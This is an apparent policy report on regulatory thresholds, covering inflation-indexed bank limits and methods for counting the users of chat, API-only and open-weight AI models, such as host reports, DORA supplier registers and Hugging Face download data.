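A fixed dollar threshold becomes stricter as prices rise. Some of the limits on banks' loans to their own executives and directors date from 1994 and others from 1979, according to Mondaq's *Federal Reserve Board Proposes Comprehensive Reforms To Rules On Lending To Insiders* (2026). Congress sometimes raises a threshold. In 2026 it raised the size limit for banks that qualify for an examination every 18 months, instead of every 12, from $3 billion to $6 billion, according to the law firm Sheppard's *Federal Reserve Expands 18-Month Examination Cycle Eligibility For Banks Under $6 Billion* (2026).

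Indexing makes such changes automatic. The thresholds for small banks under the Community Reinvestment Act rise with consumer prices every year. The FDIC, the agency that insures bank deposits, lists the upper one as $1.649 billion for 2026. In November 2025 the FDIC adopted a rule that indexes several of its other thresholds. In June 2026 it proposed raising the threshold for wind-up plans from $50 billion to $100 billion and then indexing it to inflation, the ABA Banking Journal reports.

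The Federal Reserve is planning something similar. Its vice chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, announced in October 2026 that the Fed would consider updating its asset thresholds for inflation and economic growth and then adjusting them every five years, according to Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *FRB Vice Chair For Supervision Bowman Announces Five-Region Supervisory Structure* (2026). EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* reports that the proposal was still in preparation on December 1. Given the evidence of bunching, some banks near a threshold would probably slow their growth in the fourth year and wait for the increase.

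The choice of index matters more than the timetable. In a 2026 statement, Governor Christopher Waller argues for linking thresholds to nominal GDP, the money value of everything the economy produces, because a bank's importance depends on its size relative to the economy (Federal Reserve, 2026). Suppose nominal GDP grows by 5 percent a year and prices by 3 percent. After ten years, a $100 billion threshold would be about $163 billion if linked to GDP and $134 billion if linked to prices. A bank that started at $90 billion and grew with the economy would have $147 billion, which would put it in a higher tier under the price-linked threshold but not under the GDP-linked one.

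Linking the 2019 thresholds to GDP would raise them by 41.8 percent, according to *Bowman's GDP-linked proposal would lift bank thresholds by 42%*. The $100 billion line would become about $142 billion, and five banks would leave Category III. Supporters see this as a correction. The *Letter to Prudential Regulators on Indexing* (2026) argues that banks are moving into stricter categories even though their risk relative to the banking system has not meaningfully changed.

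SVB is a good reason to be cautious about this argument. The group's assets equalled less than 1 percent of American GDP, but the government considered its failure dangerous enough to protect all of the bank's deposits, including those above the insurance limit.

### Thresholds for a service that grows faster than a bank

An AI service can grow much faster than SVB did. Suppose a rule covers chat services that average more than 45 million users over six months, and gives them four months to comply. A service that starts with 20 million users and grows 20 percent a month passes 45 million in the fifth month, but its six-month average doesn't pass that level until the seventh. When the duties begin in the eleventh month, it has about 149 million users, more than three times the threshold. A shorter averaging period would help, but most of the growth past 45 million happens during the four months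 allowed for compliance. A lower threshold that triggers only monthly reporting would give the regulator time to assemble a team before the heavier duties start.

Bunching is less likely among services that expect to keep growing fast, because they would lose too much by stopping. It is more likely among services that have levelled off near the threshold. A chat company can control its size more easily than a bank can. It could limit free accounts in countries where users bring in little money, much as the banks near $250 million cut lending in poorer areas. Lighter initial duties would give it less reason to do so. Mergers are harder to discourage, since a company just below the line could buy a popular app and cross it by tens of millions of users.

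A regulator that designates a model because of its reach could face MetLife's objection. If 60 million people use a model, a fault could affect all of them, but their number isn't evidence that the model has a fault. If the law requires such evidence, the regulator needs access to the model and its records before designating it. Legislators can avoid the problem by stating in the law whether wide use is enough to designate a model.

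Inflation erodes the $500 million revenue threshold in the American state laws, though it does not affect thresholds based on user counts. If prices rise by 3 percent a year, $500 million will be worth about $372 million in today's money after ten years. Linking the threshold to consumer prices would fix this. Linking it to the AI industry's total revenue would raise it much faster, and could release a company from its duties while its sales and user base were still growing.

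## Counting the users of chat services and API-only models

A threshold based on a model's users needs a user count for each model, but the Digital Services Act produces one only for each service. To get a count for each model, Röttger and colleagues propose that hosts report their user numbers every month and that a regulator add them up. This method is easier to use for chat services than for API-only models, because much of the use of API-only models passes through other companies' software.

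### What hosts would report

The study counts people who interact with a model directly and leaves out those who only encounter its output, such as readers of an article that a model wrote or people whose email provider uses a model to filter spam. Including them would make nearly every internet user count as a user of every major model.

Each month, a host would send the regulator a file with one line for each general-purpose model it offers and three figures on that line:

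- the registered users who sent the model more than N requests in period T through a chat window or other interface
- the internet (IP) addresses that did the same without registering
- the API customers that made more than N requests to the model in period T

The regulator would then add up all hosts' figures for the same model and month. A host needs to record only who sent a request, when, and which model processed it. Employers that run a model on an internal network would also count as hosts, but people who run one only for themselves would not have to report.

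Röttger and colleagues considered surveys but rejected them. People can say they use ChatGPT, but they often don't know which version answered them, and a regulator would have to question a large sample in each member state every month. The study leaves open whether the AI Act allows the Commission to demand reports from hosts, so its own method may need new legislation.

IP addresses overcount people who use several, but the opposite error also occurs, since 300 students in a university library may share one address.

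### Choosing N and T before anyone has the data

Röttger and colleagues would set N above one to exclude people who try a model only once, but low enough to include casual users. They consider a month a natural choice for T because hosts already track monthly use.

If a user is someone who sends more than N requests in a month, the choice of N can decide whether a model crosses a threshold. Suppose 10 million people use a model in a month. Three million send one request, 3 million send two to five, 2 million send six to 20, and 2 million send more. The model has 7 million users if N is 1, 4 million if N is 5, and 2 million if N is 20. Of these three values, only the first puts the model above a threshold of 5 million users, so a regulator that sets such a threshold also needs to fix N.

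The length of T matters for a similar reason. Someone who asks four questions a month never counts if N is 5 and T is a month, but does count if T is a quarter. The best values of N and T depend on the harm. A slanted model changes opinions through repeated conversations, which is a reason to set N higher. But one wrong answer about a drug dose can injure a person who never returns, so a lower N fits that harm better.

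Nobody yet knows how many hosts there are or how many people use each model in the EU. Röttger and colleagues therefore propose starting the reporting several months before the regulator sets exact thresholds. During this trial, hosts could report their counts at several values of N, such as 1, 5 and 20. This would take little extra work, because all the counts come from the same records.

### A low threshold for reporting and a high one for reach

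The method has two thresholds. The reporting threshold determines which hosts must send figures, based on how many people use any of a host's general-purpose models. Röttger and colleagues prefer this measure to revenue or staff numbers because a small company can have many users. They expect a threshold in the thousands of users, which would cover hundreds of hosts. A host above the threshold would keep reporting until it could show that its user count had fallen below it.

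They suggest adjusting this threshold to capture, for example, 90 percent of all users or the 100 largest hosts. These two aims can lead to similar thresholds if use is concentrated. In a hypothetical market of 10,000 hosts, where each host's users equal 100 million divided by its rank to the power of 1.5, the largest host has 100 million users, the hundredth has 100,000 and the 500th has about 9,000. The top 100 hosts then have about 93 percent of all users, counting people once for each host they use. Lowering the threshold from 100,000 users to 9,000 would bring in five times as many hosts but raise coverage only to 97 percent.

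Reports that cover most users overall can still miss many users of a particular model. If 2,000 small hosts each have 4,000 users of the same model, a reporting threshold of 5,000 users leaves out up to 8 million people. Lowering the threshold to 4,000 would include them but require 2,000 more reports.

The second threshold, which the study calls the trigger, applies to a model's total users across all hosts. It would be set at some number in the millions, and crossing it would count as one factor in assessing systemic risk. After the trial, a regulator could see how many models each possible trigger would add to those already above the compute threshold. The regulator should also check how hosts count users during the trial, since companies that expect to be near the trigger have a reason to report low figures.

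### One API customer may be five million people

For API use, the customer is the best unit a host can count, according to Röttger and colleagues. Counting API keys would be worse, because one customer can create many keys and use each for several models. Counting calls would make one busy customer look like many. But a customer whose app has 5 million users still adds only one to the count.

The study's remedy is to require the app's operator to report as well. The table shows one month's reports for an invented model available through the developer's chat interface, two apps and a cloud reseller.

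| Who reports | What it counts | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, for its chat interface | Registered users | 12,000,000 |
| Developer, for its API | Customers, including the study app | 150,000 |
| Cloud reseller, for its API | Customers, including the travel app | 40,000 |
| Study app | Registered users | 5,000,000 |
| Travel app | Registered users | 3,000,000 |
| Total | | 20,190,000 |

If only the developer and the reseller reported, the regulator would count 190,000 API customers but miss the 8 million people who use the model through apps run by two of those customers. The apps' reports would include these people, provided that the operators know they must report and record the right model. An app may request a model by its family name and receive whichever version the developer currently offers. In that case, the operator has to save the version name usually returned with each answer.

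### How much double counting matters

The total of 20.19 million is not the number of people, because someone may use the chat interface in the morning and the study app in the evening. If each host's own count is right, the number of people lies between two bounds:

largest single count ≤ number of people ≤ sum of all counts

This model has between 12 million and 20.19 million users. The number is 12 million if everyone who uses the model elsewhere also uses the chat interface, and 20.19 million if nobody appears in two reports. The model therefore crosses a trigger of 10 million users but not one of 25 million. If the trigger were 15 million, the reports wouldn't be enough to determine whether the model crosses it.

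Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that their method counts some people twice but say, without giving data, that the effect "seems negligible". They name three causes: people who use the same model through several hosts, people who use both the interface and the API of one host, and API customers that run apps, who are counted in addition to their apps' users. The last two are negligible in the example, where they can add at most 190,000, the number of API customers, which is less than 1 percent of the total.

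People who use several hosts are a bigger problem. How much they inflate the total depends on how people choose their apps:

- If 100 million people use AI services and choose among these three interfaces independently, about 18.9 million use at least one. Adding up the three interface counts gives 20 million, which is about 6 percent too high.
- If half of each app's users also use the chat interface, and nobody uses both apps, the true number is 16 million. The sum is 25 percent too high.

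Double counting is a small problem for a model whose own chat service has nearly all the users. If that service accounts for 90 percent of the sum of users across all services, the sum can exceed the true number by at most 11 percent. But an API-only model may have no dominant service. If people reach it through ten apps with 2 million users each, it has between 2 million and 20 million users, and calling the double counting negligible assumes that few people use more than one of the apps.

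A survey could narrow the range by asking people which apps they use. They may not know which model an app runs, but the hosts' reports show this. In a random sample of 10,000 people in the EU, about 110 would use the study app. Their answers would show what share of its users also use the chat interface, to within about 9 percentage points, or fewer than half a million people. A regulator would need such a survey only when a model's trigger falls between the lower and upper bounds on its number of users.

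The bounds cover only hosts that report, and shared IP addresses can make a host's count lower than its true number of users. The bounds also miss people who spread their use across several apps. If N is 5, someone who sends four requests through each of three apps is not counted, despite having sent 12.

### Switching models, agents, employees and missing records

Many chat services choose a model automatically, for example by sending easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model. If a service divides a person's 12 monthly requests equally among three models, that person counts as a user of none of them when N, the minimum number of monthly requests, is 5, and of all three when N is 1. It would be better to apply N to the person's total requests to the service, and then count the person as a user of every model that answered.

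If the count restarts with each new version, a developer that replaces its model every two months may never have a version with enough monthly reports for the regulator to act on. The regulator could carry the old version's count over to its successor unless the two differ substantially. The JRC (2025) published a companion study on how to tell from changes in behaviour when a modified model has become a new one.

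Software agents weaken the link between requests and people. An agent may call a model hundreds of times to carry out one instruction, so even someone who rarely uses it would pass any plausible minimum number of requests, N. For agents, it would be better to set a minimum number of days on which a person gave an instruction. Some agents run on a schedule with nobody present, and a company with 10,000 of these could count as one customer or 10,000, depending on whether they share an account. Hosts should therefore count the person or organisation on whose behalf the agents run.

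Whether to count the people an AI agent deals with on a user's behalf is a separate question. Tenants who write to a landlord and get a reply from an agent interact with the model directly, even if they don't know it, because they give it input and receive its output. If the agent only screens their applications, the study would treat that as indirect exposure and leave them out, even though a biased screening agent could harm them more than a slanted chatbot.

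Employees often share a company account, so a firm with 30,000 employees and an internal chat tool may be a single API customer to the developer. Under the study's method, the firm is a host and would have to report once enough employees used the tool. That would extend the duty to large banks, universities and ministries, many of which do not think of themselves as AI companies. Where a developer sells a separate login for each employee, it could report the active logins on the employer's behalf. Many employees also have private accounts, which adds to the overlap between user counts.

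Some business customers require the host to delete their prompts and the model's answers at once. The host can still make a count by keeping the account name, model and date that it uses for billing. An app that has no accounts and saves no IP addresses could turn each visitor's address into a code and keep only a small statistical summary of the codes, from which it can estimate the number of different visitors. If an operator keeps no such record, the host can still measure how much text passes through the model.

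### Tokens and revenue as substitutes

Models process text in tokens, short pieces of text that are often a word or part of a word. Hosts usually charge API customers per token. The next table compares three ways of using the same model for a month, assuming that API customers pay €2 per million tokens.

| Use | People | API customers | Tokens | API revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free chat service, 10,000 tokens per person | 5 million | None | 50 billion | None |
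| Software firm with coding agents, 50 million tokens per person | 1,000 | 1 | 50 billion | €100,000 |
| Study app, 10,000 tokens per person | 5 million | 1 | 50 billion | €100,000 |

Token counts can't show whether a model's users are a thousand programmers or 5 million people who chat or study. A new version can also double the traffic without gaining a user, because a model that reasons at length before answering may use 20 times as many tokens for the same question. Token counts are hard to compare between countries too, because the same text often takes more tokens in Greek than in English.

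The great advantage of token counts is that regulators can add them up without double counting. If only the company that runs the model reports them, each token appears in one report, however many resellers and apps stand between the model and the user. Token counts also help regulators check user counts. If a customer buys 50 billion tokens a month and reports 2,000 users, the average is 25 million tokens per user, and the regulator should ask whether the customer runs agents or has left people out. Regulators could also use a list of a developer's largest customers by tokens to find apps that should have reported but haven't.

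Tokens are a better cross-check on the number of users than revenue is. API revenue is easy to divide by country, because invoices show where the customer is, but the free chat service in the table earns no revenue. One subscription may also cover several models, so the host has to guess how to divide the money among them. If the price per token halves and use doubles, revenue stays the same. Adding up revenue across companies also counts the same use more than once, because the study app uses income from its users to help pay the developer's bill.

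### Financial firms report their technology suppliers

The EU already has a system for measuring how many organisations depend on a technology company. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, banks, insurers and other financial firms keep registers of their contracts for technology services. The three EU supervisory authorities for banking, insurance and pensions, and securities markets collect the registers and designate suppliers as critical. These registers come from the suppliers' customers, whereas the JRC method relies on hosts to report who their customers are.

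The criteria are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1502* (2024). A supplier must first pass several numerical tests, which count only services that support a financial firm's critical or important functions:

- In at least one category of firm, such as insurers, the supplier serves at least 10 percent of the firms, and its customers hold at least 10 percent of the category's assets.
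- Its customers include systemically important banks: one global one, three others, or a single other bank with a very high score for systemic importance. A parallel test covers systemic firms other than banks, where one trading venue or clearing house can be enough.
- For at least 10 percent of the firms in a category, no other supplier has the capacity to replace the service, or moving to one would be very difficult.

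The supervisors then use their judgment to assess the suppliers that pass. They consider how badly an interruption would affect the firms, how closely the important firms depend on each other, and whether the supplier relies on the same subcontractors for its critical services.

To meet the first test, a supplier must serve a large share of firms, and those firms must hold a large share of the sector's assets. Suppose the EU had 200 insurers with €8 trillion in assets. A supplier to 30 small insurers with €400 billion in assets would not meet the test, because it would reach 15 percent of firms but only 5 percent of assets. A supplier to the 12 largest insurers, which hold half the assets, would not meet it either, because it would reach only 6 percent of firms. An AI rule that counted business users could add a similar test of their size to distinguish a large bank from a self-employed translator.

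A supplier that the authorities consider critical has six weeks to object, and purely domestic suppliers are exempt, according to RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?* ESMA's *List of designated CTPPs* (2025) lists the first 19 companies designated, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as well as Bloomberg, SAP and Deutsche Telekom. Supervisors can inspect these companies and recommend changes. If serious problems persist, national authorities can require financial firms to stop using a service, according to PwC Legal's *ESAs Publish First List Of Critical ICT Third-party Providers Under DORA*.

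No company that specialises in AI models is on the list. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, said in December 2026 that AI companies would probably meet the criteria in future, but he gave no date (Reuters, *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say*). Their absence is consistent with the requirement that a service support critical functions, because using a model to draft emails would not count towards its developer's designation, even if a thousand banks did it.

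Some AI models may already be in the registers indirectly. A bank that uses Claude through Amazon's Bedrock has a contract with Amazon, not Anthropic. Under the delegated regulation, supervisors must also assess subcontractors and designate them where appropriate, so a developer could be designated as critical because banks use its models through hosts, even if it has no direct contract with any bank. An AI regulator could also ask businesses to name both the host and the model.

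Britain has a similar regime, under which the Treasury designates the suppliers. The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs* reports that it named four cloud and technology companies in July 2026 and five more in November, including BlackRock and Bloomberg. British regulators oversee only the services that matter to the whole financial system. A similar limit would suit an AI company whose model is critical to hospitals or banks but unimportant elsewhere.

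### Counting the firms that depend on each model

The FSB's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) applies the idea of supplier registers to AI. It suggests that authorities track how many critical services depend on one AI supplier, how many systemically important firms use third-party AI for critical operations, and how much time and money it would take to switch suppliers. It also proposes counting the financial firms that use each popular pre-trained model, because firms that rely on the same model may make similar trades, and prices could fall further if they all sell at once.

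That last count is close to a measure of a model's reach, and it avoids the double counting in the JRC method. A bank that uses one model through a cloud reseller, two software products and the developer's API can name the model once in its own report, so the regulator counts the bank once and has no overlap to estimate. The method would also work for other organisations that already report to a regulator, such as hospitals and electricity companies, but it would be impractical to ask 50 million consumers to keep registers.

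The available figures suggest growing concentration. In British surveys that the FSB cites, the three leading model suppliers made up 44 percent of the suppliers that financial firms named in 2024, up from 18 percent in 2022. Outside companies implemented a third of AI uses, up from 17 percent. But the firms rated only about 16 percent of those outside implementations as highly material, so many firms can use a supplier well before it becomes critical to them.

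Regulators are still far from a regular count. The FSB received 28 survey responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Fewer than half collected AI data annually and none more often, whereas the JRC method would require monthly reports. Firms also label modified models differently. Some describe a supplier's model they have modified as third-party, while others call it internally developed, which could hide their dependence on the original. The FSB adds that firms often use pre-trained models without a formal contract, so a register that lists only contracts would miss those models.

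## Estimating the use of open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without telling its developer, so nobody has a complete list of its users. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that developers of open models may not know how widely people use them, and that governments may need other ways to monitor the market. Various organisations hold partial records of this use. None is good enough on its own for a legal threshold, but together they can be used to estimate lower and upper bounds on a model's reach.

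### From upload to user

Suppose a developer publishes the weights of a model called Alder on Hugging Face, the main public repository for open-weight models. A software firm downloads them. A volunteer makes a compressed version that fits on a laptop and uploads it under another name. A legal publisher trains Alder further on contracts, which produces a fine-tuned derivative. All three then run the model, and people send it requests.

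| Step | Who can observe it | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Upload | Anyone | Nothing |
| Download | Hugging Face, with the country and an account or internet address; the public sees only a total | Whether anyone ever runs the model |
| Compressed or renamed copy | Anyone, if the copy is public | Copies that people pass on privately |
| Fine-tuned derivative | Anyone, if it is public and its maker names the original | Private derivatives, and public ones that don't name the original |
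| Running instance | The owner of the machine | Nearly all instances on private networks |
| People served | The host or employer, if it keeps usage records | Everyone who uses a copy without such records |

The AI Act's count of registered business users can be zero for a widely used open-weight model. A firm that gets Alder through a Hugging Face account or a cloud company is registered with that company, not with Alder's developer. Even if 12,000 European firms run Alder, its developer can truthfully report having no registered business users.

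### How Hugging Face counts a download

Hugging Face measures a model's downloads by counting requests for a representative file, by default a small settings file called config.json, according to its *Models Download Stats*. Counting every file would inflate the total, since a model usually consists of several. Every request for the representative file counts, even one that only checks the file's details without downloading it. The public figures also include repeat requests from the same user, according to Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics*.

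Download counts include repeated downloads by the same team but miss people who share one copy. Many software teams test their programs automatically after every change, and each test may download the model again. A team that runs 200 such tests a day could add 6,000 downloads a month. A bank that copies the model to its own servers once and offers it to 30,000 employees adds only one download. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) points out that cloud companies may also keep their own copy, so a widely used model can have few downloads.

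Hugging Face's figures exclude downloads from other sites, such as ModelScope, and count copies under other names separately. In August 2026, Hugging Face held 28,531 conversions of Alibaba's Qwen models into GGUF, a format for running models on ordinary computers. The Qwen team had published only 54 of them, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026). Hugging Face also counts GGUF downloads differently, adding one for each file, so someone who downloads a whole repository with eight compressed versions adds eight downloads.

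Hugging Face may show no downloads for a repository that lacks a file the site recognises, even though people have downloaded the weights, according to a reply in the forum thread *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing*. All-time totals can also fall. In another thread, *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* (2026), a user recorded a drop in the all-time count for DeepSeek-V4-Pro from 6.69 million on 8 June 2026 to 6.29 million the next day and 6.00 million on 13 June. Hugging Face's staff replied that it was a known issue. If a law had set a threshold of 6.5 million downloads, the model would have fallen below it on 9 June even if no one had stopped using it.

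Hugging Face has more detailed download records than it publishes. Organisations with its Enterprise Plus plan can buy logs of every request for their own models, with the country and a coded user name or internet address. A developer could use these to count different downloaders in the EU, but the logs leave out downloads of copies that other people have uploaded, so only Hugging Face could count downloaders across all the copies on its site. Even that count would show where requests came from, which may not be where the model is used. For example, a firm that rents a server in Ireland may have all its users in Poland.

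### Five years of download records

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki et al., 2025) traces 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models between June 2020 and August 2025, using internal records from Hugging Face, where several of the researchers work. It leaves out models with fewer than 200 downloads, which make up more than half of the 1.88 million models on the site but only 2.4 percent of downloads.

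*Economies of Open Intelligence* corrects the raw data in two ways. It counts at most one download per user per model per day, which would reduce the software team's 6,000 monthly downloads to 30, although the bank would still count as one. For its main results, it also counts only downloads within a year of a model's creation, because automated software keeps fetching old models that few people use. For example, vLLM, a program for running language models, automatically downloads the small model OPT-125M during its tests. In the paper's revised version, removing the one-year limit gives old models a much larger share of the total, while a six-month limit produces the same broad trends as the one-year limit.

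Until late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI accounted for 40 to 60 percent of downloads. Their share fell after the release of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that thousands of volunteers adapted. Downloads became more concentrated again in 2025, when the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen reached a combined 14 percent. Groups that repackage other developers' models, for instance by compressing them, had over 22 percent. A regulator that looked only at the original developers' pages would miss a large share of downloads.

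The study also shows that developers could rarely produce a list of downloaders. Some require people to accept terms or share contact details before downloading a model, but such models made up only about 3.6 percent of downloads in 2025 among the most popular models.

In the revised version of their paper, Longpre and colleagues call downloads a proxy for "relative attention and reuse" and warn against reading them as a measure of social impact. They also do not treat downloads as a measure of how many people use a model. The revised version leaves out models that their owners had deleted or made private before the data collection, so it understates how popular those models once were.

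### The shares of Chinese and American models

Different ways of counting downloads give very different shares for China and the United States. The study puts the two countries almost level. A table from the same project, reproduced in The Decoder's *China wins the open model race*, gives China a clear lead, and Lambert and Brand find an even larger one.

| Source | What it counts | Chinese models | American models |
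|---|---|---|---|
| *Economies of Open Intelligence* | Models created between August 2024 and August 2025, at most one download per user, model and day | 17.1% | 15.8% |
| The Decoder | Downloads in 2025 of models less than a year old | 44.2% | 27.9% |
| Lambert and Brand | Downloads of about 1,500 leading language models, November 2023 to March 2026 | 56% | 35% |

Repeat downloads probably explain part of the gap. The Decoder's table implies about 6.1 billion downloads for 2025 alone, nearly three times what the study counted over five years, so the table almost certainly includes repeat downloads. Another part depends on who is credited with a repackaged copy. In the study's figures, 57.6 percent of downloads belong to unaffiliated users and international online groups. One such group, lmstudio-community, repackages other developers' models and accounts for 16.4 percent by itself. A DeepSeek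 model it repackaged apparently counts as international rather than Chinese. Lambert and Brand track the main developers' own models, so nearly every download in their data is assigned to a country.

Chinese models still lead in newer figures. Hugging Face (2026) reported in March that they had 41 percent of the past year's downloads. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that Alibaba's models had more than 3 billion downloads over six months, compared with 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta in 2026. The Alibaba figure is hard to reconcile with Lambert and Brand's data, in which Qwen had 942 million downloads in total by March 2026 and 154 million in February. Use may have grown quickly, but some of the difference probably comes from what each source counts.

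These shares group downloads by the country where the model's developer is headquartered. If a hospital in Lyon downloads a model from a developer in Hangzhou, the download counts as Chinese. Hugging Face says models are typically most popular in the region that produced them, so global shares could poorly reflect use in the EU. A regulator would need to know the downloader's country, which Hugging Face records but does not publish.

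### Downloads as a threshold and as a warning

Röttger and colleagues reject all public measures of popularity as a basis for a legal threshold, including downloads and likes on Hugging Face, mentions on social media, search volume, academic citations and news coverage. None of these shows how many people use a particular model in a given month, or when that number passes a threshold or falls back below it. The figures also cannot be restricted to the EU, and some are easy to manipulate. Röttger and colleagues also reject surveys of the public.

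Only one model was among both the 25 most downloaded and the 25 most liked on Hugging Face in August 2026, according to The AI Wire, so downloads and likes cannot both be good measures of use. The small model all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which converts text into numbers for search software and is not used for chat, had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months.

Each download is also a single event, so download counts don't show how many people are still using a model, which is the number a legal threshold for reach requires. Hugging Face reports that interest in an open model peaks almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average. Downloads of Alder could fall by 90 percent in its third month because the firms that wanted it already have it, even as the number of people using it keeps growing.

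The standard can be lower for a signal that only prompts a regulator to ask questions. If the signal wrongly flags all-MiniLM-L6-v2, an official can dismiss the result within minutes. Missing a popular model is a more serious error, and a regulator who relied on downloads alone would make it. Models with more than 100 billion parameters account for only 1 percent of all-time downloads because few people have machines that can run them, yet a single host can serve such a model to millions of people.

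Lambert and Brand try to correct for size by comparing each model's downloads with those of others in its size class. On this measure, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B had about 17 to 20 times the expected downloads, while DeepSeek V3.2 had far fewer than expected. But DeepSeek was the most used open-model developer on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, with 31 percent of the tokens in January 2026. An early warning based on size-corrected downloads could therefore have missed one of the most heavily used model families.

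The regulator can therefore open an inquiry based on downloads, provided that it can also open one based on a second source. Lambert and Brand find that the available measures of use broadly agree, so it is reasonably safe to combine two or three of them when choosing which hosts to question. The regulator should ask Hugging Face for the number of different EU downloaders across all copies of a model. This number would exclude the software team's repeat downloads and be harder to inflate than the public counter.

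### Hosts, routers, scans, surveys and app stores

Röttger and colleagues propose reports from hosts, which would be the best evidence of use and which regulators could split by country. Hosts do not yet file these reports, so there are no figures for 2025 or 2026. For open-weight models, hosts would also need to name the original model. A company that offers a fine-tuned version of Alder as "LexAssist" may report only the product name unless the rules require more.

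Röttger and colleagues leave out people who run a model only for themselves, because they do not expect such use to matter for a threshold in the millions. This seems right for hobbyists today, since Hugging Face's 13 million registered users worldwide in 2025 were spread over more than 2 million models. It would be wrong if a phone maker installed a small open-weight model on every device it sold, because tens of millions of owners could then be running the same model privately. The phone maker knows how many devices are active in each country, so a reporting rule should treat it as a host.

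Routers such as OpenRouter already publish usage figures. In the week to 22 November 2026, customers sent and received 210 trillion tokens through OpenRouter, and six Chinese models among the nine most popular handled 111 trillion of them, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). Open models handled nearly a third of AI requests in June on the platform of Vercel, which hosts web applications, according to 龙's *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*, an article on a Chinese financial news site.

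Router data show that people use a model, but not how many people do. *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash processed 41 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in one October week, or about 176 trillion a month at that rate. If each person used 10,000 tokens a month, as in the earlier example of a chat service, the model would have 17.6 billion users, more than twice the world's population. If each user were a programmer with a coding agent using 50 million tokens a month, it would have 3.5 million users. Much of the traffic must therefore come from software or very heavy users.

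Router customers are not typical either. Longpre and colleagues considered using OpenRouter's data but found that its user base was limited and its figures were skewed towards models that have no API elsewhere. A low figure can also mislead. Lambert and Brand had data only on the ten most used open models each month. Meta's share of the use of those models fell to zero by January 2026, although developers were still building about a tenth of new derivatives on its Llama models. The published totals group models by the developer's country, not the user's. A router could group its own customers by billing address, but a customer in Estonia may run an app for users in Brazil.

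Internet scans can find some instances that no host reports. Many programs for running open-weight models include a small server, and some owners leave it open to the internet without a password. A scanner can contact millions of addresses and request a list of installed models from each server that responds. A server's address roughly indicates its country. But well-run companies keep their servers behind firewalls, so scans mostly find poorly secured ones, and whoever set up a server may have renamed the model. Scans could help a regulator discover that a model is in use in a country, but they could not support a user count because they don't show how many people use each installed model.

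Surveys can measure the use of open-weight models on firms' internal systems. A statistical office can draw a random sample of firms in each country and ask which models they run, where they run them and how many employees use them. The main weakness is that the person who answers may not know, for example because the model is part of a product the firm bought. The firm's account records may not help either. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* describes a page that shows administrators how much data each employee has downloaded, but not which models. Hugging Face also reported in March 2026 that over 30 percent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies, had verified accounts, but this figure does not show which models they run.

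Scientific papers are a limited substitute for such a survey, because researchers usually name the models they use. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) finds that among papers using a single model family, Qwen accounted for 49.9 percent of the uses of open-weight models and all Chinese families together for 60.5 percent. Google's Gemma appeared in 1.9 percent of these papers and OpenAI's GPT-OSS in 0.7 percent. Papers list their authors' institutions, so someone could break down the counts by country. But researchers choose models for reasons that matter less to a bank or a school, such as being able to inspect the weights, and most firms don't publish papers about the models they use.

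App stores record how many people in each country have installed an app, and often how many still open it. This data would help estimate the use of models that run on phones, where there may be no server to count requests. The store usually doesn't know which model an app contains, so the regulator would have to ask the app's maker. The data would also exclude desktop software downloaded from elsewhere. If an app lets users choose among several models, the number of installations is only an upper limit on how many people use each model in that app.

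### Whether to count the users of derivatives

A compressed copy should count towards the original model's reach, because compression is meant to preserve its behaviour. It is harder to decide whether fine-tuned derivatives should count. If Alder has a political slant, a version trained further on contracts probably keeps most of it and exposes its users to the same influence. The Decoder similarly argues that products built on Chinese models carry those models' narratives. It cites a study by the news-rating organisation NewsGuard, in which many of the models repeated or failed to correct pro-Chinese falsehoods 60 percent of the time.

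But fine-tuning can also remove a slant or introduce a new one. If a derivative behaves very differently, the regulator learns little about the original by adding the derivative's users to its count. Doing so also makes a developer's duties depend on the success of companies it doesn't know about. Who should be legally responsible for a modified model is a separate question. To measure reach, hosts could report users of the original and of each derivative separately, and the regulator could add the users of derivatives that still show the behaviour it is worried about.

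To count the use of derivatives toward the original model, a regulator has to know which model each derivative comes from. On Hugging Face, uploaders can name the parent model in a tag. Longpre and colleagues trace these tags back to a model with no known parent and, for some of their results, count the download toward that model. Annotators checked the derivation of the 2,875 most downloaded models by hand. About 7 percent of downloads in the annotated data were of models that had been modified at least twice, so tracing only one step back would miss some users.

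The method fails when an uploader leaves out the tag, in which case Longpre and colleagues credit the uploader. An investigator who has both sets of weights can often tell whether one model derives from the other by comparing them directly, because fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly. If a company keeps a derivative on its own servers, this comparison isn't possible unless the regulator can require access.

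Some models combine several parent models. Longpre and colleagues credit only the first parent listed, because they calculate shares, which have to add up to 100 percent. User counts compared with a fixed legal threshold don't have to add up to a set total. If 2 million people use a model that combines Alder and another model, the regulator can add all 2 million to each parent's count, since both parents may influence those people.

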